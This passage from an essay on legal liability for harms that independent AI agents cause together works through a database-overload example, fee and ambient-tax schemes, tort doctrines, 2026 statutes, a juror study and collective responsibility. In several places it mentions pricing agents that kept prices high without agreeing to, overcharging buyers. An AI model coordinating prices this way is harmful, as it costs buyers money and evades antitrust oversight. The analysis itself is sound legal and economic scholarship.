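In the database example, suppose an operator with verifiable logs pays 5 for every thousand requests it sends. An operator without logs pays a flat 50 an hour, as if it had sent 10 thousand requests. Let m be the hourly cost of keeping the logs, including any loss of secrecy.

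- Without logs, the fee does not depend on the operator's requests, so it sends 10 thousand. It gains 50 and pays 50, which leaves nothing.
- With logs, it sends 5 thousand, gains 37.5 and pays 25, which leaves 12.5 − m.

The operator therefore keeps logs if they cost less than 12.5. This is close to the best choice for everyone. If the other three operators send 5 thousand each, an operator that starts keeping logs reduces the damage by about 28 and gives up 12.5 of its own gain, so its logs are worth about 15.6 to the group. Raising the flat fee would not persuade an operator whose logs cost more than 12.5, because that operator would do better to stop using the database.

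The same fee is much harder on small operators. Suppose a small operator's first requests are worth only 6 per thousand instead of 10. It cannot afford the flat fee, because it would gain only 18 even from 6 thousand free requests. With logs, it sends 1 thousand requests, gains 5.5 and pays 5, so it leaves if the logs cost more than 0.5. The owner could exempt small operators, but large ones would then have a reason to split into several small accounts.

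An ambient tax can also serve as the less favourable rule, but only if it costs operators more than the rule for those who keep logs. With random traffic, a charge of 10 per thousand on total load above 20 costs each well-behaved operator 16 an hour on average. Paying 5 per thousand for its own requests would cost it 25, so it would refuse to keep logs even if they were free. The owner could fix this by giving operators with logs their first 5 thousand requests free. They would still send only 5 thousand, because each further thousand would cost 5, so they would pay nothing. Logs would then be worth keeping at any cost below 16 an hour.

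Logs become more valuable when the other operators are unreliable. If one of them sends 10 thousand requests instead of 5 thousand, the average ambient bill for operators without logs rises from 16 to 52. An operator that doesn't know the others may therefore pay a lot for records that separate its bill from theirs.

Once some operators keep logs, others may have to follow. Suppose four operators send 20,000, 10,000, 5,000 and 5,000 requests, and these numbers are fixed. The owner charges 5 per thousand requests, bills operators with logs for what they sent, and splits the rest of the charge equally among those without logs. If nobody keeps logs, each pays 50. The two smallest operators would pay only 25 each with logs, so they keep them if the logs cost less than 25. The other two then split the charge for the remaining 30,000 requests and pay 75 each. The operator that sent 10,000 would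 pay only 50 with logs, so it also keeps them if they cost less than 25. The largest operator never needs logs, because the owner can work out its requests by subtraction.

This chain breaks if logs cost more than 25, because no operator then wants to be the first to keep them. It also depends on identifying every operator, since responsibility for an unidentified agent's requests would fall on someone else. Operators' incentive to keep records also depends on whom a court would hold responsible when evidence is missing.

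Operators might keep logs but leave some requests out. If each of the four operators reports 5 thousand requests and the owner measures 21 thousand in total, the owner knows that a thousand are missing but not whose they are. It can then apply a small ambient tax to the gap alone, charging every operator 6 for each missing thousand. Hiding a thousand requests saves an operator 5, so the tax makes hiding them unprofitable. The honest operators would also pay 6 whenever somebody cheated, and ordinary users' traffic could create a gap even if no operator had cheated. The owner would need to measure that traffic separately before treating a gap as evidence of cheating.

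## What do courts do when they cannot tell who caused the harm?

A victim who sues for damages normally has to prove that the harm would probably not have happened without the defendant's wrongdoing. If the evidence is missing, the victim loses, so an operator that keeps no logs can avoid liability. Since the 1940s, courts have made exceptions for victims who can prove that somebody wronged them but not which of several wrongdoers caused the harm. They developed these exceptions for hunting accidents, drugs and asbestos, and each one fits only some of the harms that AI agents can cause together.

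### When one of several parties did it

In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters fired at a quail in the direction of a third man, and a pellet hit him in the eye. Both had been careless, but nobody could tell whose gun had fired the pellet. Each hunter was 50% likely to have fired it, and the usual standard of proof is more than 50%, so the victim would have recovered nothing from either. The Supreme Court of California instead required each hunter to prove that the pellet was not his. Neither could, so each was liable for the whole loss.

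Lawyers call this alternative liability. The victim must still prove that every defendant was careless and that one of them caused the harm, and must normally sue everyone who might have done so. Some harms from AI agents would qualify. Suppose two companies' agents can both edit a customer's files, both carelessly run deletion commands, and nobody knows which command erased a contract. The slow database would not qualify, because all four operators contributed to the damage and the only question is how much each did.

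Alternative liability also gives careful operators a reason to keep logs. Suppose the erased contract costs 100, and two operators split the cost because neither can show that its agents didn't cause the loss. Over many such losses, an operator whose agents cause only a fifth of them would pay 50 each time without logs but an average of 20 with them, because it would pay the full 100 only when its agents were responsible.

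The same court faced a much larger group of possible culprits in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Pregnant women had taken DES, a drug meant to prevent miscarriage, and some of their daughters developed cancer many years later. About 200 companies had made the drug, and few daughters could find out whose pills their mothers had taken. The judges thought alternative liability would be unfair because the company responsible might not be in court. They made each defendant liable for a share of the loss equal to its share of the market, unless it proved that it had not made the pills the mother took.

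Under market-share liability, the victim must still show that the product was harmful and essentially the same whoever made it, and must sue companies that supplied a substantial share of the market. Many American courts have refused to extend the rule to asbestos products because some of these products are much more dangerous than others. AI agents built on different models and given different instructions vary at least as much. The rule would fit better if many operators ran the same faulty agent and nobody could tell whose copy had done the damage.

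Database requests are fairly interchangeable, but a court would need to know each operator's share of the load, which nobody knows. A court could use a substitute, such as how many customers each operator has, but this would weaken deterrence. Suppose that four operators each have a quarter of the customers and that each one's agents do 100 of damage a year. If one operator makes its agents half as harmful, total damage falls from 400 to 350 and that operator's bill falls from 100 to 87.5. It saves 12.5 by preventing 50 of damage, the same as under an equal split.

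### When each party added to the risk

*Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002) concerned workers who had breathed asbestos dust at several jobs and later developed mesothelioma, a cancer. Each employer had wrongly exposed them, but scientists could not tell which exposure had caused the disease. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, held that to hold an employer liable, a victim only had to show that the employer's breach had materially increased the risk.

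Four years later, in *Barker v Corus*, the same court decided that each employer should pay only in proportion to the risk it had created. Parliament quickly reversed this for mesothelioma, so its victims can again recover full damages from one employer. The *Barker* rule still applies to other harms that a court treats like the one in *Fairchild*. The victim must prove that the defendant broke a duty and added to the risk, that nobody can scientifically prove who caused the harm, and that the other possible causes worked in the same way.

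Suppose agents from five companies carelessly publish reports making the same false claim about a medicine, and a chatbot trained on all five then gives a patient dangerous advice. Even with complete records, it might be impossible to tell which report led to the advice. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce considered such problems in its July 2026 legal statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, by Lavy, Munden and colleagues. According to Deka Chambers' *You could be liable for not using AI* (2026), the statement suggests that AI's "black box" nature might lead a court to approach causation differently, as in *Fairchild*.

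A missing log, by contrast, leaves a gap in the evidence rather than in the science. Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) explains that the taskforce expects experts to fill some of these gaps by experiment, for example by reviewing an AI system's prompts and testing different scenarios. Such experiments would be much harder for a harm that depended on thousands of messages between several companies' agents.

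### When more parties acted than the harm required

Another exception covers overdetermination, as when the four operators crash the database. In a similar example from the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, three people carelessly lean on a parked car and push it over a cliff. All three are liable, even though any two would have been enough.

English law has a comparable principle of material contribution to damage. According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), it applies when several parties each broke a duty of care and contributed to a single harm, although no contribution was necessary or sufficient by itself. Courts already apply it to industrial disease and medical negligence. The UK Supreme Court has recently endorsed it as a more general principle, and the taskforce sees "no reason in principle" why it could not apply to AI.

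The Supreme Court reasoned in a similar way in a 2021 insurance case, *The Financial Conduct Authority v Arch Insurance (UK) Ltd and Others*. Businesses had claimed for losses from the COVID-19 pandemic under policies that covered outbreaks of disease nearby. The court held that local infections could count as a cause of the losses in combination with many others elsewhere, even if the local infections were neither necessary nor sufficient to cause those losses. The court was interpreting insurance contracts, however, so its decision does not settle who must pay for harm caused by carelessness.

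The crashed database fits the principle of material contribution almost perfectly, but its owner would still have to show that each operator broke a duty. Negligence law also rarely compensates purely financial losses, which may include slow answers and extra server costs. American website owners have sometimes sued for trespass instead. In *eBay v. Bidder's Edge* (2000), a federal court ordered a company to stop its automated searches of eBay's site, although they made up less than 2% of the requests eBay received. The court reasoned that if it allowed the searches, other companies would start their own, and together they could overload the site. In 2003, the Supreme Court of California limited such claims to cases in which the computer system suffers actual damage or impairment.

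### Who pays once several parties are liable

Joint and several liability applies only after a court has found several defendants liable for a loss it cannot divide. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a victim who loses $100,000. A jury finds the victim 1% at fault, a rich company 1% and a poorer company 98%. The victim can collect $99,000 from the rich company, which can then try to recover most of it from the poorer one. Many American states have moved to proportionate liability, under which each defendant owes only its own share, or apply joint and several liability only to a defendant with at least 50% or 51% of the fault.

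When AI agents jointly cause harm, the rule's main benefit is that the victim does not have to calculate anyone's share. If all four operators were liable for the crash, the database's owner could collect the whole 100 from one of them, and that operator could then claim against the other three. The operators know more about their own agents than the owner does, and they could divide the 100 among themselves using the Shapley value or another formula.

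A victim can win without proving which wrongdoer caused the harm if the wrongdoers acted together. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) describes an American rule that makes people liable for harm done under a common plan, or for giving substantial help to someone else's wrongdoing. If two drivers race on a public road and one of them hits a pedestrian, both may have to pay.

Independent AI agents usually have no common plan. The pricing agents kept prices high without agreeing to, and American antitrust law generally does not forbid companies from merely following each other's prices. Buyers could therefore have no claim for the overcharge, even with a record of every price.

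### A negligence rule can deter all four operators

Even if a court can hold all four operators liable, the way it divides the damages affects how they behave. Under strict liability, careful operators pay too, and an equal split leads all four to send 8,000 requests an hour instead of 5,000. *Joint and Multiple Tortfeasors* (Landes and Posner, 1980) and *Sharing Damages Among Multiple Tortfeasors* (Kornhauser and Revesz, 1989) explain how a negligence rule can avoid this problem. Under that rule, a careful defendant pays nothing, so careless defendants cannot shift part of their damages to careful ones.

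In the database example, the court would treat sending up to 5,000 requests an hour as reasonable care. It would then divide the whole damage among the operators that sent more than that.

- If the other three send 5, an operator that sends 10 gains 50 but owes the entire damage of 78. By sending 5, it gains 37.5 and owes nothing.
- If the other three send 10, an operator that also sends 10 gains 50 and owes 50. By sending 5, it again keeps 37.5.

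Each operator therefore does better by meeting the standard, whether or not the others do. Holmström's theorem does not rule this out, because the court looks at each operator's own requests. When everyone sends 5, nobody is careless, so the database's owner and other users bear the remaining damage of 50.

Negligence works particularly well for the crash, where pivotal payments failed. Suppose the crash costs 100 and reasonable care means sending no more than 6.25 thousand requests. If all four operators send 10 thousand and the court accepts a material contribution as enough, each operator owes 25 and keeps 25. An operator that cut its requests to 6.25 thousand would owe nothing and keep 43, even though the database would still crash. The other three would then owe 33 each, giving them an even stronger reason to cut back. Once all four do so, the database no longer crashes.

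A standard is hard to apply because the court has to see each operator's requests, not just the total, and has to choose the right level. If it set the standard at 3 or 7 instead of 5, operators would follow it and the net gain would be 84 instead of 100, which is still better than the 64 they achieve under an equal split. The right standard may also differ between operators, since the same request can be worth much more to one than to another.

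Courts also tend to ask how carefully someone did something, and less often how much of it they did. A court might find that every agent followed the website's rules and worked properly, and overlook that each operator ran too many agents. Reasonable care is even harder to define for a pricing agent, because a court would first have to decide what price it should have charged.

### Defendants who cannot pay

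The threat of large damages does little to deter an operator with few assets. Suppose one database operator has assets of 10. If it meets the standard, it gains 37.5. If it sends 10 thousand requests instead, it gains 50 and loses its assets of 10 in court, for a net gain of 40. The owner collects only 10 of the 78 in damage. In this example, any operator with assets below 12.5 would ignore the standard.

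Joint and several liability helps the victim only if another careless defendant can pay. Suppose two careless operators send 10 each and two careful ones send 5 each, causing total damage of 112.5. If one of the careless operators has only 10 to pay with, the owner recovers 66 under proportionate liability but the full 112.5 under joint and several liability. If the solvent operator then starts taking care, it owes nothing, and the owner is again left with one wrongdoer that cannot pay.

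Some courts and legislatures take an intermediate approach and divide an insolvent party's share among the others. Nguyen and colleagues describe a 1983 California case, *Paradise Valley Hospital v. Schlossman*, in which two solvent defendants had shares of 10% and 40%. The court raised their shares to 20% and 80%, keeping the same ratio between them. American law usually divides the missing share in proportion to fault rather than equally.

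*Governing AI Agents* (2025) considers basing liability on who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to repair it, which is more practical than basing it on blame. This would often make the company that developed or deployed the agent liable, since the user may have little money. But a rich company cannot always prevent the harm. For example, the developer of a widely used agent may be able to limit how fast the agent sends requests, but cannot know how many other developers' agents are using the same database. Another solution is to require operators to hold assets or insurance before their agents can act.

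### The law in December 2026

No country appears to have a statute written for harm that independent AI agents cause together, but several recent laws cover part of the problem. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product and applies to products released from 9 December 2026. Victims must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. If two or more "economic operators" are liable for the same damage, their liability is joint and several.

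The directive's economic operators are manufacturers, importers and other suppliers, so it does not automatically cover a company that only uses someone else's agent. Only individuals can claim, and only for injury and certain damage to property or data. The directive would not cover the database's slow answers or the pricing agents' overcharges. However, if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for a victim to prove a defect or that it caused the harm, a court can presume either one once the victim shows that it is likely.

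The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022, which would have made it easier to prove that a defendant's fault led an AI system to cause harm. The Commission withdrew it in 2025. Each member state's own rules on causation therefore still apply to claims based on carelessness.

The UK relies on its existing law. According to Mills & Reeve, the taskforce concluded that most chatbots and generative AI tools are probably not "goods", so the country's strict product liability law would not cover them. An organisation such as a hospital can still be liable for harm from a supplier's AI system if it had a duty it could not delegate, and can then claim a contribution from the supplier. The taskforce's statement does not bind judges.

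In the United States, most of the law is at state level. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants from blaming an AI's autonomy. It applies to anyone who developed, modified or used the system, but does not divide responsibility between them. A Colorado law that takes effect in January 2027 divides responsibility among developers and deployers according to their relative fault, but only for discrimination claims about important decisions that an automated system influenced.

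Nguyen and colleagues found no American state with strict liability for AI products. In Axios's *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, the law professor Ryan Calo said that courts are unlikely to impose it on AI makers under current law if the courts consider the technology socially useful. Victims would then have to show carelessness in testing, releasing or monitoring the system. Senator Mark Warner has introduced the AI AGENT Act of 2026, which The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* describes as a federal framework for consumer-facing agents.

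Two older state laws may be a better model for joint harms. Nevada and Oregon generally limit each careless defendant's liability to its own share of the damages, but both keep joint and several liability for some kinds of pollution.

### How jurors divided the blame for an AI system

In the United States, juries often decide how much each party was at fault. Nguyen and colleagues studied how jurors might do this when an AI system is involved, citing the Nevada and Oregon laws in their November 2026 study. They asked each of 199 Americans to judge two of four fictional cases. The cases were about a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and the deletion of a business's files. Each involved a single AI system, the company that deployed it, a user and a victim.

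Participants first divided the fault among all four. The researchers then told them that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot be at fault, and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three.

Of the 190 participants who passed the attention checks in both cases, 69 (36%) had blamed the AI system in at least one case. Nguyen and colleagues examined 97 answers that had blamed it. In 71 of them (73%), the victim, the user or both received more blame in the second round. Part of this increase was arithmetic, because removing the AI system raises the other parties' percentages. But in 26 of 95 answers (27%), the victim or user received more than their proportional part of the AI system's share.

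Three participants first divided responsibility for the leaked manuscript in the same way: 10% to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI system. The table shows their second answers and what each would mean for a $100,000 loss if the victim's own fault reduces the award and the user has no money.

| What the participant did | Victim / deployer / user | Victim collects, proportionate liability | Victim collects, joint and several liability |
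|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the AI's share to the deployer | 10% / 55% / 35% | $55,000 | $90,000 |
| Scaled up the other shares | 12% / 47% / 41% | $47,000 | $88,000 |
| Moved blame to the victim and user | 25% / 30% / 45% | $30,000 | $75,000 |

In the last part of the experiment, the researchers explained how the law would turn percentages of fault into money. They told some participants about rules with a threshold, such as joint and several liability, where a small change in fault can greatly change what the victim receives. These participants moved a party across the threshold in only 10 of 258 answers, compared with 3 of 131 from participants who heard only about rules without such jumps. Overall, findings that favoured the victim rose by 3.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 7.6), but none of the four rules had a statistically significant effect by itself.

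People who did cross a threshold tended to give a new reason that did not mention money. One raised the deployer's fault from 10% to exactly 51%, the level at which the deployer would have to pay for everything, after assuming that the company had promised to keep the manuscript safe. The case description mentioned no such promise.

Nguyen and colleagues recommend joint and several liability for companies and people that deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care and together cause an indivisible harm. They expect few jurors to invent fault just to make a rich defendant pay. The rule would not help when blame shifts only to the victim, as it did in 23 of the 97 answers. The study also involved one AI system at a time, and jurors judging forty operators whose agents had never malfunctioned might behave differently.

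### Does existing law leave a gap?

Some scholars think courts already have most of what they need. *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms* (Herbosch, 2025) argues that today's agents resemble ordinary products more than people assume, and that developers should bear most of the responsibility because they can usually prevent harm most cheaply. Users should answer for risks they understood. Herbosch would still change some rules, for example by treating poor training data as a manufacturing defect, which would make developers strictly liable. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) adds that courts already face doubts about causation in medical malpractice cases.

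In those malpractice cases, a court can award damages for a lost chance by multiplying the loss by the probability that the doctor's mistake caused it. Suppose an operator's carelessness raises the chance of an outage from 30% to 50%, and an outage costs 100. If an outage happens, there is a 40% chance that the carelessness caused it, so the operator owes 40. Outages happen half the time, so it pays 20 on average, which is how much its carelessness raises the expected damage. But if several other operators were already certain to crash the database, this operator's carelessness would not raise the probability of an outage, and it would owe nothing.

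Abraham and Sharkey similarly argue in *Untangling AI Liability* that ordinary principles, with small adjustments, can solve many of the problems AI seems to pose. A court can judge whether a company behaved reasonably without knowing how its model works. The law professor Anat Lior gave Axios the example of a self-driving car that runs a red light. A court could infer fault from that without examining the car's software.

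These arguments are strongest when one system does something obviously wrong. Srinivasan, writing for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal* in 2026, considers a chain of agents from three companies in which the first hires the second, which hires the third. The harm comes from the combination, not from any one agent's output. American product law has rules for faulty components, but they assume a manufacturer chose the parts in advance, whereas here agents chose other agents while working. An employer is responsible for work it authorised, but no person authorised this particular combination. Joint liability might apply, but the victim would need a record of what passed between the agents.

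Srinivasan proposes mandatory logs and verifiable identities for agents, and a statute for dividing liability among their developers. The statute could impose joint and several liability, divide the loss by fault, or presume that the developer of the coordinating agent is mainly responsible unless it proves otherwise. The last option would give the victim an obvious defendant, but only when there is a coordinating agent, which is not the case for the four database operators or the competing pricing agents.

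Others also see gaps in current law. Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, calls for three legal changes. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, is particularly concerned about the developers of AI models. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it is unclear whether existing liability law suits general-purpose AI, partly because so many parties share responsibility. *Law at the Speed of AI* suggests that legislation may have to settle how contracts between operators affect claims from outsiders.

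The two sides are mostly talking about different harms. Herbosch is probably right that courts can handle a careless operator or a defective agent, and the exceptions for uncertain causes would let them handle several careless operators too. But nearly all of these doctrines require somebody to have broken a duty or sold a defective product. If every agent worked as intended and every operator behaved reasonably by current standards, better evidence about causation would not help the victim. Parliament or a regulator would first have to set rules for operators, such as a limit on how many requests each one can send.

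### Treating the group as a firm

The law can hold a group responsible instead of looking for an individual wrongdoer. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Distributional AGI Safety* that it already does this with companies. When a company's employees together cause harm, the victim can sue the company without working out which employee was to blame. They suggest creating similar legal and technical structures for groups of AI agents, but would still want records that identify the agents responsible for dangerous behaviour.

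This seems workable for agents that regularly do business together, such as Srinivasan's chain of three. Their operators could form a company, give it enough money to pay claims, and agree in advance how to divide its costs. A victim could then sue one defendant that is able to pay. But unless the company must hold a minimum amount of money, the operators could use it to limit what they pay, since shareholders normally lose only what they invested.

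The four database operators share no property, make no joint decisions and may not know of one another, so a regulator would have to make them join a group. The group would be liable for the full damage, but dividing that liability among its members would bring back Holmström's problem unless its managers could measure and limit each member's requests. The managers might be better able to do this than a court, because they could require meters as a condition of membership and act before the damage occurred.

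If the law treated competing sellers that use pricing agents as one entity, it could legalise the coordination that harmed the buyers. A single company is free to set one price for all its products, and American antitrust law does not treat an agreement between a company and its own subsidiary as a conspiracy. To avoid this, the law would have to treat the sellers as one entity only for the purpose of paying damages.

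## Is it fair to charge operators who did nothing wrong?

Any charge that depends on what a group did can fall on a member that behaved well. Suppose the database's owner uses an ambient tax, charging every operator 5 for each thousand requests of total load above 20 thousand an hour. Three operators send 10 thousand each, and the fourth sends 5 thousand, the amount that is best for the group. The total load is 35 thousand, so each operator owes 75. The three careless operators gain 50 each from their requests, so each loses 25 overall. The careful operator gains only 37.5, so it loses 37.5 overall, more than each of the others.

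The careful operator could not reduce its bill by proving that it behaved well. Even if it had sent nothing, the load would have been 30 thousand and the operator would have owed 50.

Operators can also owe money through bad luck. When ordinary users' visits make the load vary at random, the rate has to double to 10. In about 2% of hours, those visits would push the load at least 8 thousand above the target, and each operator would owe 80 or more even if all four had sent the right amount. This problem is easier to fix, because the owner could refund everyone the average bill of 16 an hour, and the good and bad hours would roughly cancel out over a month. But a fixed refund can't protect an operator whose neighbours keep sending too much.

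In theory, a careful operator should not have careless neighbours. Miceli and Segerson (2004), in *Punishing the Innocent along with the Guilty*, point out that every member of such a scheme is a potential polluter, and that identical members all make the same choice, so they are either all innocent or all guilty. If the four operators respond to the tax as intended, they all send 5 thousand and nobody pays. But the students in Spraggon's experiments often didn't make the best choice, and others had to pay tax as a result.

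### Is it a tax or a punishment?

A fuel tax only puts a price on driving, whereas a punishment also expresses blame and so requires somebody who deserves it. Criminal courts take that requirement seriously. Dillbary and Miceli (2023), in *Of Sinners & Scapegoats*, describe a 1999 rape case in Michigan in which DNA evidence pointed to identical twins. Nobody could prove which one was the attacker, and both remained free.

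Civil courts are more willing to make the wrong person pay, because their main aim is to compensate the victim. Miceli and Segerson give the example of employers, who often have to pay for harm their employees cause. Few people regard this as a serious injustice to the employer. Both hunters in *Summers v. Tice* also had to pay, but unlike the fourth database operator, they had both been careless.

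Treating the ambient tax as a price justifies only part of the careful operator's bill. Its own 5 thousand requests raised the bill from 50 to 75, so only 25 is a price for what it did, and the rest is due to its neighbours' requests. Compensation doesn't justify the whole amount either, because the four operators together pay 300 for a load of 35 thousand that does 153 of damage.

Dillbary and Miceli contrast civil and criminal law. Civil liability cannot exceed the total harm, so each defendant's expected share shrinks as the group grows, but criminals cannot share their sentences. An ambient tax resembles a criminal penalty in this respect, because every operator pays the full charge however many others pay it too. The scheme can't drop this feature, since operators that split the cost of the damage would go back to sending too much.

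How much the label matters therefore depends on the size of the charge. An operator that gains 37.5 an hour and occasionally owes 2 because of its neighbours has little reason to complain, since every business bears some costs that others cause. But a bill of 75 is twice that hourly gain, and if it bankrupted a small company, calling it a tax would do little to help.

Insurance offers another way to justify collective payments. Drawing on work by the law professor Daryl Levinson, Miceli explains in *Collective Responsibility* (2013) that if members pay premiums in proportion to the risk each one adds, nobody pays for anyone else's guilt. But the database's owner doesn't know how much risk each operator adds. Equal premiums would overcharge the careful operators and give the others no reason to improve.

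The public may not accept these distinctions. Pereira and van Prooijen write in *Why we sometimes punish the innocent* that people generally think it unfair to punish a whole group for what a few members did. They studied whether support for such punishment rises when the group seems to be a single unit. Four companies that have had no contact with each other hardly seem like a single unit.

### Fining everyone or looking for the culprit

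The economists Miceli and Segerson have worked out when it is better to penalise a whole group than to look for the person responsible. In their model, one member has done something wrong and the rest are innocent. An authority can fine every member, which guarantees that the culprit is fined, or it can spend money to find a suspect and fine only that person.

Suppose one of four operators gains 20 by causing some harm. A fine of 20 on all four removes the gain. So does a fine of 80 on one operator chosen at random, because the culprit has a one-in-four chance of paying it. Either way, the three innocent operators together pay an average of 60 per offence. Now suppose a tracing program selects the culprit 72% of the time. A fine of 28 on the operator it selects also removes the gain, and the innocent operators together pay an average of only about 8.

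Miceli and Segerson prove that when deterrence is the aim and the authority can choose how much to spend on detection, individual fines are better than group fines, provided some detection is worth paying for. Group fines can win only when the aim is to give the culprit a fitting punishment after the event. Let B be the benefit to society of fining the culprit an amount F, let σ be the social cost of taking one dollar from an innocent person, and let n be the size of the group. Fining everyone is then worth

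B − (n − 1) × σ × F.

With n operators, fining one at random is worth 1/n as much as fining all of them. If B is 40, F is 10, σ is 1 and there are four operators, fining all of them is worth 10 and fining one at random is worth 2.5. The tracing program would raise the value of an individual fine to 26, minus its running cost, so it would be better than fining everyone if it cost less than 16 per incident.

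The result depends on poor detection, and it is surprising because collective punishment sounds like a harsh deterrent and an unfair way to treat people. Miceli and Segerson think poor detection explains why collective punishment was common in ancient societies, which had no police and valued proportionate revenge.

The model fits an incident with one culprit, such as when one of the two companies' agents erased the contract. It doesn't directly describe the overloaded database, because every operator contributes to the overload. Still, the same reasoning supports metering each operator's requests if a meter is cheap, because a careful operator that pays only for its own requests owes the same amount whatever the others do.

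However, an authority may not bother to find out who caused the harm. Dillbary and Miceli show that if an authority treats fines as costless and ignores the harm to innocent people, its best way to deter crime is to spend nothing on identifying the offender. They argue that police forces often behave like this when they stop large numbers of people to catch a few. A platform that kept the money from an ambient tax would have even less reason to find out which operators were careful.

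### Could rival operators watch one another?

Group penalties seem more justifiable when the members know more than the authority does. Levinson (2003) and other scholars argue that such penalties encourage members to control one another beforehand and to identify the culprit afterwards. In *Ybarra v. Spangard*, a 1944 California case, a patient was injured during an operation and the medical staff would not testify against each other. The court let the patient collect from several of them jointly.

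The law professor Saul Levmore considered a harsher version of this rule, which Miceli illustrates with a loss of $500. The court threatens to charge each person in the operating room $600 unless the culprit comes forward, so the culprit saves $100 by confessing and paying the $500. But if nobody confesses, innocent people must pay $600 each, and the culprit may guess that the court would not dare to carry out the threat. Miceli and Segerson add that group members have a reason to turn in somebody, though not necessarily the guilty party. AI operators could falsely implicate others by editing their own logs, unless the logs were signed and sealed.

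The best-known success of mutual monitoring is the Grameen Bank of Bangladesh, which Varian (1989) examines in *Monitoring Agents with Other Agents*. The bank lends to villagers in groups of five. Two members borrow first, and the others can borrow only if those two repay on time. The bank recovered 98% of its loans, while conventional lenders in the country recovered 30% to 40%.

The villagers choose their own groups, and Varian shows why that can fail. In a simple model, a good borrower's project returns a profit and a bad borrower's project returns nothing. The bank interviews one member of each group and approves or rejects the whole group. A bad borrower can offer to share their loan with the other members in exchange for a place. If everyone borrows at once, the others refuse the bribe only if their own projects would more than double their money. If members borrow in turn and a default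 stops the later loans, four good borrowers would refuse a bad fifth member as long as their projects made a profit of more than a third.

Later evidence suggests that the joint penalty may matter less than the Grameen Bank's record implies. Karlan and Giné (2008) studied a Philippine bank that removed group liability from randomly chosen lending groups. After three years, defaults had not risen and the groups had grown larger. The bank had originally used groups to screen these borrowers, so the trial is better evidence about monitoring than about choosing members. Stiglitz (1990), in *Peer Monitoring and Credit Markets*, notes that joint liability moves risk from the bank to neighbours who are less able to bear it. An ambient tax can likewise move risk to small operators who are less able to bear it.

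AI operators have few of the villagers' advantages. They did not choose one another, and none of them can see how many requests the others send. They do have a strong motive to police one another, because each one's extra requests raise the others' bills. But each would rather leave the policing to somebody else, and this problem gets worse as the group grows.

Operators would find it easier to help each other than to spy on each other. Varian proves that an authority gains more from a monitor who makes good behaviour easier than from one who makes bad behaviour harder by the same amount. For example, operators could share data that their agents had already retrieved, so that each operator needed fewer requests.

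Watching rivals closely could also make collusion easier, as it did for some of the pricing agents. A joint fine for overcharging would give sellers a respectable reason to share the information a cartel needs. Dillbary and Miceli also cite historical research on merchants whose cities were collectively responsible for them. The merchants had a strong incentive to form guilds that monitored members and controlled who could join. AI operators that paid for each other's requests would likewise want to keep newcomers out, including potential competitors.

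A neutral body could reduce these dangers by collecting each operator's request count and keeping it secret from the other operators. But that body could then bill each operator for its own requests, and the collective charge would be unnecessary.

### The problem of many hands

A careful operator might have less reason to complain if everyone who contributed to a joint harm shared responsibility for all of it. In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson argued that it is often very hard to assign moral responsibility when many people produce an outcome together, and called this the "problem of many hands". The philosopher Philip Pettit later described a "problem of no hands", in which a group is responsible for an outcome but none of its members is.

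*Responsibility Gaps* (Da Silva 2024) discusses an example from Pettit in which a committee of three must decide whether to cut pay at its firm to fund safety measures. The committee might vote separately on whether the danger is serious, whether the measures would work and whether workers can afford the cut. If each member votes no on a different question, every question passes by two votes to one, and the committee imposes the cut although all three members think it unjustified.

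Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, think that Thompson and Pettit gave up on individual responsibility too quickly, mainly because of the method philosophers had used to look for it. Their later paper, *Voids or Fragmentation*, proves that in a large class of situations where no one person dictates the outcome, rules can guarantee that somebody is always responsible only if the rules allow different people to be responsible for different features of the outcome. For example, one database operator might be responsible for the failed queries at noon and another for the slow answers overnight. That would support billing operators different amounts, whereas an ambient tax bills them all the same amount.

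Pettit and Christian List developed the idea that some groups are agents in their own right. In *Christian List on Swarms*, an interview by Franklin and Rachman (2026), List gives three conditions for this. The group must represent its surroundings, have goals, and be able to act on those surroundings in pursuit of its goals. A company can meet these conditions, but a crowd moving through a public square does not, even if its movement has patterns nobody planned.

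The four database operators are much more like the crowd. Each company may be an agent, but together they have no common goal. In *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible*, Storrs-Fox makes a similar point about a firm's left-handed employees, who share a feature but do not act together. On this view, there is no group to blame for the overload, and so no group blame to pass on to a careful member.

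Storrs-Fox also doubts that every organised group containing AI agents can be blamed for what it does. Current AI systems arguably don't understand moral matters, so a group of people and AI agents is culpable for an action only if people played a suitable part in bringing it about. A company that handed all its decisions to agents might therefore not be morally to blame for its actions, though a regulator could still charge it.

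Operators could instead accept liability in advance. List has proposed that regulators allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if the system can act as a moral agent or somebody has agreed to accept liability. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, objects that such agreements fill a gap in responsibility only where there is already an independent reason to hold the group responsible. The objection matters little when an operator agrees to answer for its own agents, but it matters more when a website's terms make every visitor answer for all the others, because a small company that needs the data may have no real choice about accepting.

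### Duties to hold back and to organise

Even without a group agent, individuals may have duties to prevent a joint harm. Kahn (2023), in *Essentially Aggregative Harm, Restraint, and Collectivization*, considers harms that come from many uncoordinated actions and are worse than the sum of the wrongs traceable to each action alone. In one example, 20 people release chemical A into a lake, 30 release B and 40 release C. Each chemical is harmless alone, but together they form a gas that kills six people.

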